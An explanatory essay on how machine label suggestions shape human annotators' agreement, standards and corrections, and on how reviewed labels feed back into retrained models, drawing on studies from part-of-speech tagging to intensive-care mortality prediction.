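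GPT-4's labels may have been better. The unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, and a tired crowdworker could easily overlook one of 20 themes. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident and said they understood the task better. But they did no better on test questions with fairly clear answers, so there is no sign that the suggestions improved their basic understanding.

Comparing GPT-4's labels with a second model's would not have been a very good way to check them. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the unassisted workers' labels, close to GPT-4's 0.47 against the same workers. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the people, much as the two parsers did better on each other's corrected data than on human-made labels. The models may have agreed because they shared a sensible reading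 of the themes or because they made the same mistakes, and these scores can't distinguish between the two.

Experts have shown a similar pattern to crowdworkers, who might be unusually easy to influence. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts analyse interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first drew up lists of topics. Two worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The other two could see 22 topics suggested by GPT-4, and their joint list had only 12. They mostly merged or removed the model's topics and added few of their own.

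All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of these, including "policing and surveillance", which the experts strongly defended even though it covered only about 6% of the text. This is another omission, but at an earlier and more consequential stage, because nobody can later assign a passage to a topic that isn't on the list. With two experts in each group, the difference in list length could partly reflect personal style.

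The next stage allows a better comparison, because each expert saw GPT-4's suggestions while assigning topics to one interview and worked without them on another. The table shows how well GPT-4 appeared to perform when Choi and colleagues treated the experts' answers as correct.

| | Experts without suggestions | Experts with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the experts also gave | 44% | 71% |
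| Share of the experts' labels that GPT-4 also gave | 58% | 80% |
| Experts' speed (words per minute) | 96 | 225 |

Here the suggestions saved a lot of time, unlike in the New York experiment. The difference may be because assigning topics to hour-long interviews offers more time to save, and because the crowdworkers had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. The speeds are based on three people, since they exclude one expert who was interrupted.

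The gain in speed and the shift towards GPT-4's labels may have the same cause. An expert who judges whether a suggested topic is acceptable has less to do than one who considers all 20 topics for each paragraph, and is more likely to finish with GPT-4's answer. This trade-off could be worthwhile for a quick overview of eight interviews, but it makes the corrected labels a bad test of how well GPT-4 understands Indian policy.

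### Agreement is not accuracy

When two people give an item the same label, researchers usually treat their agreement as evidence that the label is reliable. This is reasonable if the two people labelled the item separately and from scratch, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If both saw the same machine label, they may agree because it influenced them both.

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that each item has two possible labels, and two annotators working alone are each right 80% of the time. A machine then proposes a label for each item. Each annotator copies the machine's label on a random share of the items and judges the rest as before. The table gives the results for a good machine and a bad one.

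| Share of labels copied | Accuracy, machine 90% right | Agreement, machine 90% right | Accuracy, machine 70% right | Agreement, machine 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 68% | 80% | 68% |
| 50% | 85% | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| 80% | 88% | 90% | 72% | 87% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Agreement rises with both machines, although the labels improve with the good one and get worse with the bad one. A team that sees agreement climb from 68% to almost 90% therefore cannot tell whether its labels have improved or got worse.

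Many researchers report *Cohen's kappa* instead of simple agreement, since it allows for the chance that two people agree by luck:

κ = 1 − (1 − p₀)/(1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the agreement they reached and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. This doesn't solve the problem. If both labels are equally common, pₑ is 0.5, and copying 80% of the bad machine's labels raises kappa from 0.36 to 0.73 while accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. Kappa corrects for luck but not for a shared suggestion.

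Marcus and colleagues wrote in 1993 that consistency "tells us nothing about the validity of the annotators' corrections", so they also compared the tags with a benchmark. In their experiment, consistency and accuracy both improved. In the Czech experiment, consistency improved slightly and accuracy stayed about the same. Labels may therefore improve when agreement rises, but someone has to check them separately to find out. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo likewise measured agreement between annotators on ambiguous videos separately from agreement with the consensus.

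For subjective tasks, there may be no benchmark to check labels against, and disagreement among labellers may be worth keeping. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had people label social media comments about the housing market, partly for how worried the writers were. The same people labelled one set of comments on their own and later corrected a language model's labels for another set. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly.

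The model's labels did not shift in a similar way between the two sets, which makes it less likely that the annotators converged because the comments in the second set were different or easier to agree on. Practice is harder to rule out, since the annotators had already done a full round before they saw any machine labels. Francis and colleagues see the convergence as an erosion of human subjectivity, but some of the disagreement that disappeared may have come from carelessness. It would help to know whether the annotators gave the same answers when they labelled the same comment twice. If they did, their disagreements were real differences of opinion that the final data had lost.

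Inflated agreement can also distort comparisons between people and machines, because researchers often treat the rate of human agreement as a rough upper limit on a program's accuracy. In the Penn experiment, annotators agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked by hand and on about 96% when they corrected the same program's output. To avoid this inflation, Berzak and colleagues had pairs of students independently tag 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, with a different reviewer for each version. Agreement was 95.7%. A well-known automatic tagger had already scored 97.2% on similar text, and Berzak and colleagues describe automatic tagging as having passed human agreement.

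The tagger was not necessarily more accurate than the students. Two people who are each right on 97.8% of the words, and never make the same mistake, will agree on about 95.7% of them. A tagger that is right on 97.2% would be slightly less accurate than either person. The 97.2% may also be too high, because the answer key was the Penn Treebank, whose annotators made it by correcting another tagger's output.

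## Do reviewers' standards themselves change over time?

If a reviewer labels the same items differently before and after working with the machine, without seeing its labels either time, their correction standard has changed. The machine's labels have to be hidden because a reviewer might otherwise follow the label on the screen and return to their old judgement as soon as it disappears.

A rising acceptance rate does not show that reviewers' standards have changed, because the model may have improved. Suppose reviewers accept 98% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, as in the first worked example. If the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the acceptance rate will rise from 84% to 91% even though the reviewers' standards have stayed the same.

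### What the test has to rule out

People who label the same items twice change some of their answers even when nothing has influenced them, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose a reviewer labels 400 items blind and agrees with the machine on 300. After some months of working with the machine, they label the items again and change 60 answers. If 30 changes are towards the machine's answer and 30 are away from it, agreement is still 75%, and the reviewer has probably just been inconsistent. If 50 are towards it and 10 are away, agreement rises to 85%.

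Practice could also produce part of that rise. If the machine is usually right, a reviewer who gets better at the task will agree with it more often, even without seeing its labels. The test therefore needs a second group of people who do the same amount of work without the machine. If A₁ and A₂ are the rates of agreement with the machine in the first and second blind rounds, then

effect of exposure = (A₂ − A₁ for people who used the machine) − (A₂ − A₁ for people who did not).

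If agreement in the second group rose from 75% to 79%, exposure would account for the other 6 points of the first group's 10-point rise. Some of the items also need answers from an independent expert, since moving towards the machine's labels can be an improvement.

Ordinary inconsistency can be large. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had about 30% of the raters repeat their work two months later. The correlation between first and second scores was only 0.22 for raters without machine suggestions and 0.49 for raters with them, where 1 would mean both rounds put the translations in the same order. The raters with suggestions had the machine's marks to guide them in both rounds, so their higher correlation doesn't mean their own standards were steadier. A correlation also can't show whether scores rose or fell overall.

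### Machine marks can make raters stricter

In this study, raters who started from machine marks were stricter than unaided ones. A program using GPT-4 marked possible errors in German translations of English passages that averaged 18 words. The raters, who were professional translators, then added, removed or changed marks and scored each translation out of 100, with no suggested scores from the program.

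Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, collected ratings of the same material from two groups who saw no machine marks.

| | Errors marked per passage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 1.51 | – |
| Raters who started from its marks | 1.63 | 76.7 |
| Unaided raters, first group | 0.45 | 81.8 |
| Unaided raters, second group | 1.00 | 84.5 |

The number of marks is weak evidence of strictness, because the second unaided group marked more than twice as many errors as the first. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the raters' different backgrounds explain this. Under another marking scheme, one team marked 0.53 errors per passage and another marked 3.37. Much of the rise from 0.45 to 1.63 could therefore come from who was in each group.

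The lower scores are more convincing evidence of strictness, because both unaided groups scored the translations higher. More marks don't necessarily mean lower scores, since the second unaided group marked more errors than the first and still gave higher scores. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan suggest that the pre-filled marks drew raters' attention to a translation's flaws before they scored it.

Some of this strictness was probably justified, because the aided scores for individual passages were closer to an earlier expert evaluation than the unaided scores were. The strictness may also have been uneven, because the aided raters, like the GPT-4 program, ranked GPT-4's own translations first. According to the study, the method favours translation systems built on the same model as the program that marks the errors.

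These differences between groups were measured while the marks were on the screen. Nobody removed the marks afterwards to test whether the raters had become stricter in general.

### Acceptance over a few hours

Raters in the study removed, kept and added about as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, and Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan conclude that the raters did not learn to over-rely on the machine. This is good evidence that over-reliance does not develop quickly, but each person worked for only a few hours, so a habit that takes months to form would not have appeared.

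Raters also accepted fewer of the machine's marks after it appeared to miss an error. The researchers corrupted some translations and left the corrupted part unmarked. One sentence about a postponed meeting, for example, ended with "squirrels are never". Raters accepted 84% of the machine's marks in the document just before a corrupted one and 73% in the document just after it.

This looks more like a temporary loss of trust than a change in what raters counted as an error. With 12 planted misses per 100 passages, acceptance must have recovered fairly soon if it was back at 84% before the next miss. The reaction was also slightly misdirected, because a missed error is a reason to search the unmarked text more carefully, but these raters became more doubtful about the errors the program did mark.

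Raters with machine marks do seem to have read the unmarked text. They found 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for raters without marks. Clinicians who worked from pre-filled hospital notes, however, overlooked more of what the software had missed. The results may differ because a sentence that ends in nonsense about squirrels is much easier to notice than an unmarked medical term.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) looked at acceptance of suggested labels over two rounds. (The lead author, Tilman Beck, did not run the emissions experiment.) In each round, 21 social science students labelled 100 tweets according to whether they supported the government's measures against the virus, opposed them, mentioned them neutrally or did not mention them.

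Seven students worked without suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from a fixed model and accepted 73% in the first round and 72% in the second. The other seven saw suggestions from a model that, in the second round, also learned from each student's labels, and they accepted 68% and then 69%. The study concludes that the students remained critical of the suggestions.

Reviewers' standards may well have changed, but a steady acceptance rate is weak evidence that they did. Suppose a model labels 70% of tweets correctly, and students at first accept 90% of its correct labels and 30% of its wrong ones, which is 72% of all labels. If they later accept 84% of the correct labels and 44% of the wrong ones, they still accept 72% overall, although their judgement has become much worse.

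The tweets with expert answers can't show whether the students' standards changed. Students with the fixed model got 90% of these tweets right in the first round and 92% in the second, while those who worked alone got 74% and then 68%. But the model had trained on these tweets, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time, so a student who accepted every suggestion would have done better than any group.

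The researchers also excluded one student who accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second on each tweet. This was a sensible way to protect data quality, but it left the clearest case of over-acceptance out of the average. A third round in which everyone worked without suggestions would have given much better evidence of whether the students' standards had changed.

### Judgements made before seeing the machine's answer

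Other experiments come closer to the test because they record what people think before they see the machine's answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran a series of these with 1,401 participants in total, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the first experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the AI called about 65% of them sad. The experiment tested whether people's *first* answers, given before they saw the AI's, would shift as they gained experience with it.

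They did. Participants called 49.9% of the groups sad before they met the AI and 56.3% while they worked with it. The effect size, *d*, was 0.84, meaning that the averages differed by 0.84 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. The bias also grew over the 300 trials. There were 50 people in each of four conditions:

| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
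|---|---|---|---|
| AI's | AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI's | Another person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Another person's | AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Another person's | Another person's | about 51% throughout | about 51% throughout |

Participants' judgments shifted most when the answers came from an AI and they knew it. How the answers were described seems to matter in itself, because human answers also had an effect when participants believed they came from an AI.

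This shift could reflect a change in people's estimate of the probabilities in the decision rule, with no change in their idea of a sad face. Someone who thinks the AI is competent, and notices that it usually answers "more sad", may reasonably conclude that sad groups are more common and guess "sad" when half a second is too short to be sure.

In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average raised people's own estimates from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high (*d* = 0.28). In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with this algorithm had a bias of 5.0 points by the end (*d* = 0.72). The effect was reliable within the study, but most of the algorithm's error did not transfer to people.

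An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5, and a follow-up with another 50 people also found an improvement. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot's measures showed equal influence. Reviewers may therefore be poor judges of whether a machine has changed their standards.

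The third experiment was the closest to a before-and-after test. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and made the same kind of choice again. The share of choices going to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, it went from 28% to 27%. The difference between the groups was moderate (*d* = 0.46), and a follow-up with a slightly different task found the effect again.

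The study had a control group, and the same people did the same task with no AI output beside it. But the second round came right after the pictures, and participants may have guessed what the researchers were interested in. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of these effects last.

### After the machine is switched off

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) removed the AI halfway through an earlier version of their tissue-sample task. The AI was always wrong about samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right about the rest.

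In one experiment, people who had an AI's help misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for people who worked alone. After the AI was switched off, the first group still misjudged 18%, and the second group 5%. More than half of the excess errors disappeared at once, which suggests that people had mostly been following the label on the screen, but the rest persisted without it.

In another experiment, almost all of the effect persisted after people stopped using the AI. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37% of these samples with its help and 33% afterwards without it. Those who worked alone first misjudged only 7%, but 37% once they had the AI's advice, so starting with a good standard did not protect them. About four in five participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

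The bias also spread to samples that the AI had never labelled, which is hard to explain as memory for particular items. On five samples split exactly 50/50, people who had started with the AI gave the answer that matched its bias 3.7 times on average, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it.

In 2026, Vicente and Matute repeated the comparison with a control group that never had the AI's help. Once everyone was working alone, people who had used the AI without a warning still made more errors than the control group. People who had been warned about AI errors did not clearly differ from either group. Warnings appeared to help in the earlier experiments, but their benefit is therefore less certain than the carry-over.

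The whole task took about 13 minutes and was new to the participants. The result shows that a machine's influence can last a few minutes after its labels are gone. The standards of a translator with twenty years of experience might be harder to shift, or might shift further after a year of daily exposure.

### When errors become rare

A reviewer's standard can also move because the mix of items changes. As a model improves, its obvious errors become rarer, and reviewers may start to count smaller faults as errors.

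Levari and colleagues (2018) found this kind of category widening in simple judgements. When they made blue dots rare in a long series of blue and purple dots, people began to call some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

People sometimes widen a category when examples of it become rare, which seems to contradict the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, treats both effects as reliable and cites work by Lyu and colleagues on what determines which one occurs. People who were told after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare target, while people without this feedback widened the category. Reviewers of machine labels seldom find out whether a particular correction was right, so they may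 also widen their categories.

A change in reviewers' standards could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a model improves from 90% to 98% accuracy while reviewers continue to leave 30% of its errors in place. If they still change only 2% of right labels, the acceptance rate rises from 91% to 97%. If they have become fussier and change 8% of right labels, it stays at 91%. The team would then think that neither the model nor the reviewers had changed, even though the model was making four fifths fewer errors and the reviewers were wrongly changing four times as large a share of its correct labels.

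Whether this counts as a decline depends on the task. A publisher may be glad if its editors start fixing clumsy phrases once the machine stops making grammatical mistakes. But in a medical database with fixed definitions, the same change would make this year's labels inconsistent with last year's.

Researchers can distinguish a widening standard from the effects of practice or tiredness only if they include people for whom the examples stay common. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* did this with students who judged whether each of 240 statements was part of a mental illness. Clear cases of illness fell from a third of the statements to about 4% for some students and stayed at a third for others. Reviewers in an ordinary workflow all see the same improving model, so their records contain no such comparison.

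### Criteria that form during grading

The before-and-after test assumes that reviewers start with a standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that this may not be true when people grade language model output. Their tool, EvalGen, helps developers write automatic checks for a model's answers. GPT-4 suggests criteria, such as tone or length, and the developer edits them and marks a sample of answers as good or bad. The tool then picks the checks that best match those marks.

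Shankar and colleagues studied nine developers who use language models at work. The developers needed criteria to grade the models' answers, but grading helped them work out what the criteria were. Even those who graded some answers before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterward, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before they have seen the answers.

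A change in a reviewer's standards can be learning. Suppose a developer wants short summaries of customer complaints and starts with the rule that a summary must have no more than two sentences. The tenth summary is short but leaves out the refund the customer asked for. The developer adds a rule that summaries must include customers' requests and marks down two earlier ones that broke it. Those grades changed because an example revealed something the developer already cared about but had not thought to write down.

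A developer who defers to the model would instead stop expecting summaries to mention the refund because the model keeps leaving it out. Neither developer would reproduce their original grades, so a before-and-after comparison would count both as having drifted. The reason for the change and its direction would help to distinguish them. The first developer can explain the new rule, apply it to another model's summaries and use it to reject answers they previously accepted, while the second has moved towards whatever this model produces.

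The distinction is not always clear. In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests some of the criteria, so a developer may learn to care about a quality because a machine proposed it. And people who grade only one model's answers will mostly develop criteria for that model's faults. If the model always included the refund request in its summary, they might never think to require it, and would then have no rule for a later model that left it out.

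The study had nine participants and one task, so it can show that criteria drift happens but not how common it is or when it stops. Because criteria can drift, people should practice grading before the first blind round of the before-and-after test. Without practice, their criteria may still be forming during that round, and some of the later change will be ordinary learning.

### Months and years

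Few studies follow reviewers for months, and most of the long records count approvals instead of collecting blind labels. The software company's review data covered more than two years, and Anthropic's figures show that experienced users more often let its coding agent run without asking for approval. Neither source can show how those people would have judged the same code before they started using AI.

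SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes an unusual case that lasted three years. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Toronto children's hospital, reads ultrasounds of children with swollen kidneys. She also oversaw an AI model that predicted how serious each child's condition was. The model was in a "silent trial", in which researchers observe its predictions without using them to guide care.

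Rickard found that she could anticipate the model's predictions. Over the three years, the share of these children she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%. The hospital's researchers attribute this to her repeated exposure to the model and call it "induced belief revision". They think the change was good for patients, but suggest limiting such exposure where one person provides most of the critical care, because a model could also make practice worse.

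The case suggests that a machine can change an expert's judgement even when none of its labels take effect. But it concerns one person, and three years of reading ultrasounds for up to 100 children a month would probably change anyone's judgement. The researchers recognise that collecting and labelling data for a model can also alter a clinician's intuition before the model makes any predictions. The hospital could have separated the model's influence from that of ordinary experience by having Rickard and a colleague who never saw the model read the same old ultrasounds at the start and again at the end.

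## What happens when accepted labels train the next model?

Teams often retrain a model on labels that people have reviewed, so errors that reviewers leave uncorrected can return as training data. At the software company SAP, for example, a classifier sorts users' comments by topic, two people continuously correct its labels, and the team retrains it on the results in batches. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the model from getting worse and improving it over time.

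### The simplest loop

Let e be the share of a model's labels that are wrong, d the share of wrong labels that reviewers fix (the catch rate), and o the overcorrection rate. After review, the data contain the errors people left, (1 − d)e, and the errors they added, o(1 − e). If the next model learns these labels perfectly, its error rate is

e′ = (1 − d)e + o(1 − e).

With the rates from the first worked example, d = 0.7 and o = 0.02, a model that starts with 10% errors has a successor with 4.8%, then 3.3%, then 2.9%. The error rate stops changing when e′ = e, which happens at

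e* = o/(d + o),

or about 2.8% here. Each round closes 72% of the remaining distance to that limit.

Default acceptance does not necessarily make a model worse. Reviewers who leave 30% of the errors in place still improve the model, because they get another chance to correct the same kinds of error in the next round. If they changed no labels, the error rate would stay at 10%.

The limit does not depend on how good the first model was. A model that started with 1% errors would get worse until it reached 2.8%. At that point, for every 1,000 labels, reviewers would fix about 19 errors and introduce about 19 new ones. Reviewers would still be changing almost 4% of labels, which would look like useful work in the edit log, but the model would no longer improve.

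The formula assumes that people review the current model's labels in every round, that their rates stay the same, and that the model copies its training labels exactly. Real models don't copy exactly. If each new model added errors on another 2% of items, the limit would double to 5.6%. But a model may not reproduce some of the reviewers' mistakes, because random slips have no pattern to learn. Beck and colleagues cite Fort and Sagot's finding that errors in corrected data are more systematic than the errors people make when they label from scratch. A model would therefore tend to average out the slips and learn the earlier machine errors.

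### Which errors survive

Reviewers catch some kinds of errors more often than others. Suppose the first model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 conceptual ones in every 1,000 labels. Suppose also that reviewers never change a correct label, and that they catch 82% of the obvious errors and 31% of the conceptual ones, the rates for spelling errors and misapplied definitions in the emissions experiment.

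| | Obvious errors | Conceptual errors | Total | Share that the next review catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50 | 50 | 100 | 57% |
| After one round | 9 | 34.5 | 43.5 | 42% |
| After two rounds | 1.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 | 34% |
| After three rounds | 0.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% |

The model now makes a sixth as many errors, but about 98% of them are of the kind that reviewers rarely notice. In the last column, the reviewers' overall catch rate falls from more than half of the first model's errors to less than a third of the latest model's, although their ability to spot each kind of error has not changed. A manager who saw only the overall rate might well conclude that the reviewers had become careless.

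The example is probably too optimistic about conceptual errors, because it assumes that reviewers catch another 31% of them in each round. That assumption is reasonable if different reviewers notice different errors. But if they all misread the same definition, they will accept the same wrong labels every time, and the number could stay at 34.5 indefinitely.

Some teams look for bad labels by checking where a newly trained model disagrees with its data. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which describes a system that recognises objects in images, examines the model's errors after each training round and corrects a label only if a review finds it at fault. This is a sensible way to find isolated mistakes, but it is less likely to find the conceptual errors in the table, because a model that has learned a wrong label will agree with it and the label won't be flagged for review.

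### If reviewers' rates change

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the catch rate may fall as the model improves. If it fell from 70% to 35% while overcorrection stayed at 2%, the limit would rise from 2.8% to 5.4%.

But reviewers who expect few errors probably also change fewer correct labels. The limit depends only on the ratio of o to d, so if both rates halve, the model improves more slowly but reaches the same limit. The three reviewers from the earlier signal detection example show how much the ratio matters.

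| Reviewer | Wrong labels fixed | Right labels changed | Errors after one round | Errors after three rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 2% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Lower sensitivity | 50% | 2% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

The cautious reviewer produces worse data than the original reviewer in the first round but a better model by the third. A team that needs only one dataset might want its reviewers to correct freely, while a team that retrains every month might want them to correct more sparingly. This holds only if the reviewers are equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. If the catch rate falls because they have stopped reading, the model keeps its errors.

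Reviewers may also become fussier once the obvious errors are gone. If they still caught 70% of errors but changed 8% of correct labels, the error rate would level off at 10.3%, slightly higher than that of the model they started with.

### Where the loop can settle

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) replaces fixed rates with a general curve, which plots the quality of the answers people give with a model's help against the quality of the model itself. If the next model learns those answers perfectly, its quality equals theirs. Each new version is therefore better than the last where the curve lies above the diagonal, because people improve on the model, and worse where it lies below. Quality stops changing at a *stable point*, where the curve meets the diagonal and people neither improve nor harm the model's answers.

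The error formula gives a straight line that meets the diagonal, where labels are as accurate as the model, only once, at 97.2% accuracy. Other curves may meet it several times, and then the accuracy of the first model can determine whether retraining improves quality. Suppose people who work with a 60% accurate model produce labels that are 55% accurate, because its many errors confuse them, while people who work with an 80% accurate model produce labels that are 88% accurate. A company that launched the 60% model would see quality fall with each retraining, while one that launched the 80% model would see it rise.

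The company may be unable to tell which is happening. In an example from Sühr and colleagues, a firm trains a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses, which the previous model influenced, and then scores the new model on how well it matches those diagnoses. Nobody knows the patients' true conditions, so the score can't show whether the diagnoses are right.

They needed a task with known answers to estimate a real curve, so they chose the knapsack problem. Participants saw 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and had three minutes to pack the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. The analysis included 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed ten such problems. Some worked alone, and others saw a solution from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92% of the best possible value.

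People scored much higher than the weak models whose solutions they saw. Those who saw the 72% model's solutions scored 89.4%, and those who saw solutions from the 92% model scored 92.6%. The improvement over the 92% model was too small to distinguish from zero, so Sühr and colleagues put the stable point at about 92%. On this curve, if a company launched the worst model, its successor would score about 89%.

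The result is encouraging, but participants who worked alone under the same bonus scheme scored 90.9%, so the loop would end only about one point above unaided people. Seeing the weakest model's solutions may have slightly lowered people's scores, though that difference could be chance. The stable point could be somewhat higher than 92%, because the study tested no model better than that.

More importantly, Sühr and colleagues didn't retrain a model from one round to the next. To save money, they trained all six models in advance on perfect solutions and drew the curve through the results. A model trained on people's answers might make mistakes that people find harder to notice, and they accept that real retraining would probably produce a different curve.

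The knapsack task also makes correction unusually easy. The screen showed the total value of the participant's own selection next to the value of the model's, so anyone could see which was better. Even so, some people submitted solutions worse than the model's. If everyone had taken the better of the two, the stable point would have been higher. Someone who checks a translation or a theme has no such number and may be less likely to improve on a weak model.

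### A signal that does not come from the model

Reviewers can also pull a model towards the right answer when its label influences them heavily. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, writes the average label for an item as

αf + βh,

where h is the current model's prediction and f is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, such as a reviewer's own view of the item's quality. The weights α and β give the strength of each.

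Suppose reviewers score translations out of 100, and each final score is 60% their own judgement and 40% the machine's suggestion. If the machine scores a translation 20 points too high, the final score is 8 points too high. A model trained on these scores will also be 8 points too high, and the next two models will be off by 3.2 and then 1.3 points, so anchoring on the machine's suggestions slows the correction but does not stop it.

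Hardt proves that retraining can converge even if the model's influence is much stronger than the signal, provided the training method penalises large predictions enough. If the weights are the same for every item, the model then recovers the signal up to a constant factor, so it ranks the items correctly but may get the size of their scores wrong.

The outcome depends on whether the signal stays independent of the model. If, in the same example, the reviewers' own standard also moves a tenth of the way towards the machine's score in each round, the model and the reviewers settle together at about 2.9 points too high. Nothing then corrects the error, because they agree. It is small on a 100-point scale, but the reviewers could no longer detect it. Retraining can undo the effects of temporary anchoring, but a lasting change in standards would become part of what the model learns. The evidence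 for such lasting changes is still thin.

### When retraining spreads errors

The error formula assumes that each uncorrected error leads to one error in the next model. But a model generalises from its examples, so one wrong label may produce several new errors.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of about 31,000 stays in intensive care. Their model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may give the patient comfort care instead of treatment. The patient then dies, and the record makes the prediction look correct. To reproduce this, the researchers changed a survivor's label to death whenever the model had wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it.

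When doctors always trusted the model, false alarms increased with each update. In this setting, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one retrained every year, although retraining on clean labels would have been better still. Partial trust slowed the damage considerably. In one test, AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed level while false alarms rose, so a team watching only AUC would have missed the problem.

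False alarms grow because each one adds a false death to the records and nothing removes any. The next model therefore predicts more deaths and flags patients who resemble those the previous model wrongly flagged. Adam and colleagues reset the model's alarm threshold after each update to keep false alarms at 20%, but they set it using the corrupted records, as a hospital would have to.

A calculation shows why that fails. Of 900 patients who would survive, the first model flags 180. Those 180 now count as deaths, so the records contain only 720 survivors. The next model can flag the same kinds of patient again, plus 20% of the 720, and still appear to have a false alarm rate of 20%. Its true rate is 36%, and the following model's is 49%. In practice, records from before the first model's launch would slow this increase.

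The error formula can include this effect. If each uncorrected error leads to g errors in the next model, and reviewers add none, then

e′ = g(1 − d)e.

Errors grow if g(1 − d) is greater than 1, where d is the share of errors that reviewers catch and g is the number of new errors each uncorrected error produces. With a catch rate of 70%, g would have to exceed 3.3. With the 31% catch rate for conceptual errors, 1.5 would be enough. Fairly imperfect reviewers could therefore keep the errors they can see from growing, but the errors they usually miss might still multiply.

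Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied what makes the problem worse. They mostly assumed that every wrong prediction became a label, but also tested partial correction. One model had a false alarm rate of 20%, and the simulation randomly corrected half of its false alarms. Another had a false alarm rate of 10% and no correction. Both added about the same number of wrong labels to the first update, but the model with partial correction deteriorated much less.

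Adam and colleagues point out that random correction and a stricter alarm threshold leave different wrong labels behind. Random correction removes errors of every kind, including those the model is most sure about, while a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones. Real reviewers don't correct at random, so their corrections may help less. If they mainly fix the obvious errors, the rest will still form a pattern that the next model can learn.

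Frequent updates did little extra harm when the researchers kept all the earlier records, but much more when they discarded older records as new ones came in. The study also used credit-risk data to test three automatic methods for finding the labels that the model had corrupted, and none did better than chance.

These simulations are close to the worst case, and the 2022 paper also found that a low enough error rate prevents the decline. Most labelling teams can also recheck a label they doubt, for example by asking someone to look at an image again, whereas a hospital can't find out whether a patient who died would have lived with treatment.

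### How the most common answer takes over

A model can also exaggerate a tendency in its data without any change in what reviewers do. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether the women are doctors or nurses. If two thirds of the labels are "nurse", a model that always gives the most likely answer will label all of the women nurses. When its labels are added to the training data, the share of "nurse" labels rises. A model that chose "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would leave the share unchanged.

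In the earlier example of obvious and conceptual errors, suppose the model can't tell the 50 conceptual cases apart. After review, 69% of them still have the wrong label, so a model that always gives the most common answer would repeat the error in all 50 cases rather than in 34.5, and the reviewers' corrections to them would have no effect. The obvious errors would disappear after one round, because 82% of those cases now have the right label. Corrections might therefore need to reach a majority of similar cases before the model learns anything from them.

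Taori and Hashimoto studied loops in which nobody corrects the model's labels, but people label some new items themselves. In each round, the data gain m items with human labels and k items with labels from the current model. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. If δ does not grow as the data do, the total increase in bias can never exceed

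δ(m + k)/m,

however many rounds there are. If machines supply half of the new labels, the bound is 2δ, and if they supply 80%, it is 5δ. A steady supply of human labels therefore limits the damage, but the bound is useful only if δ is small.

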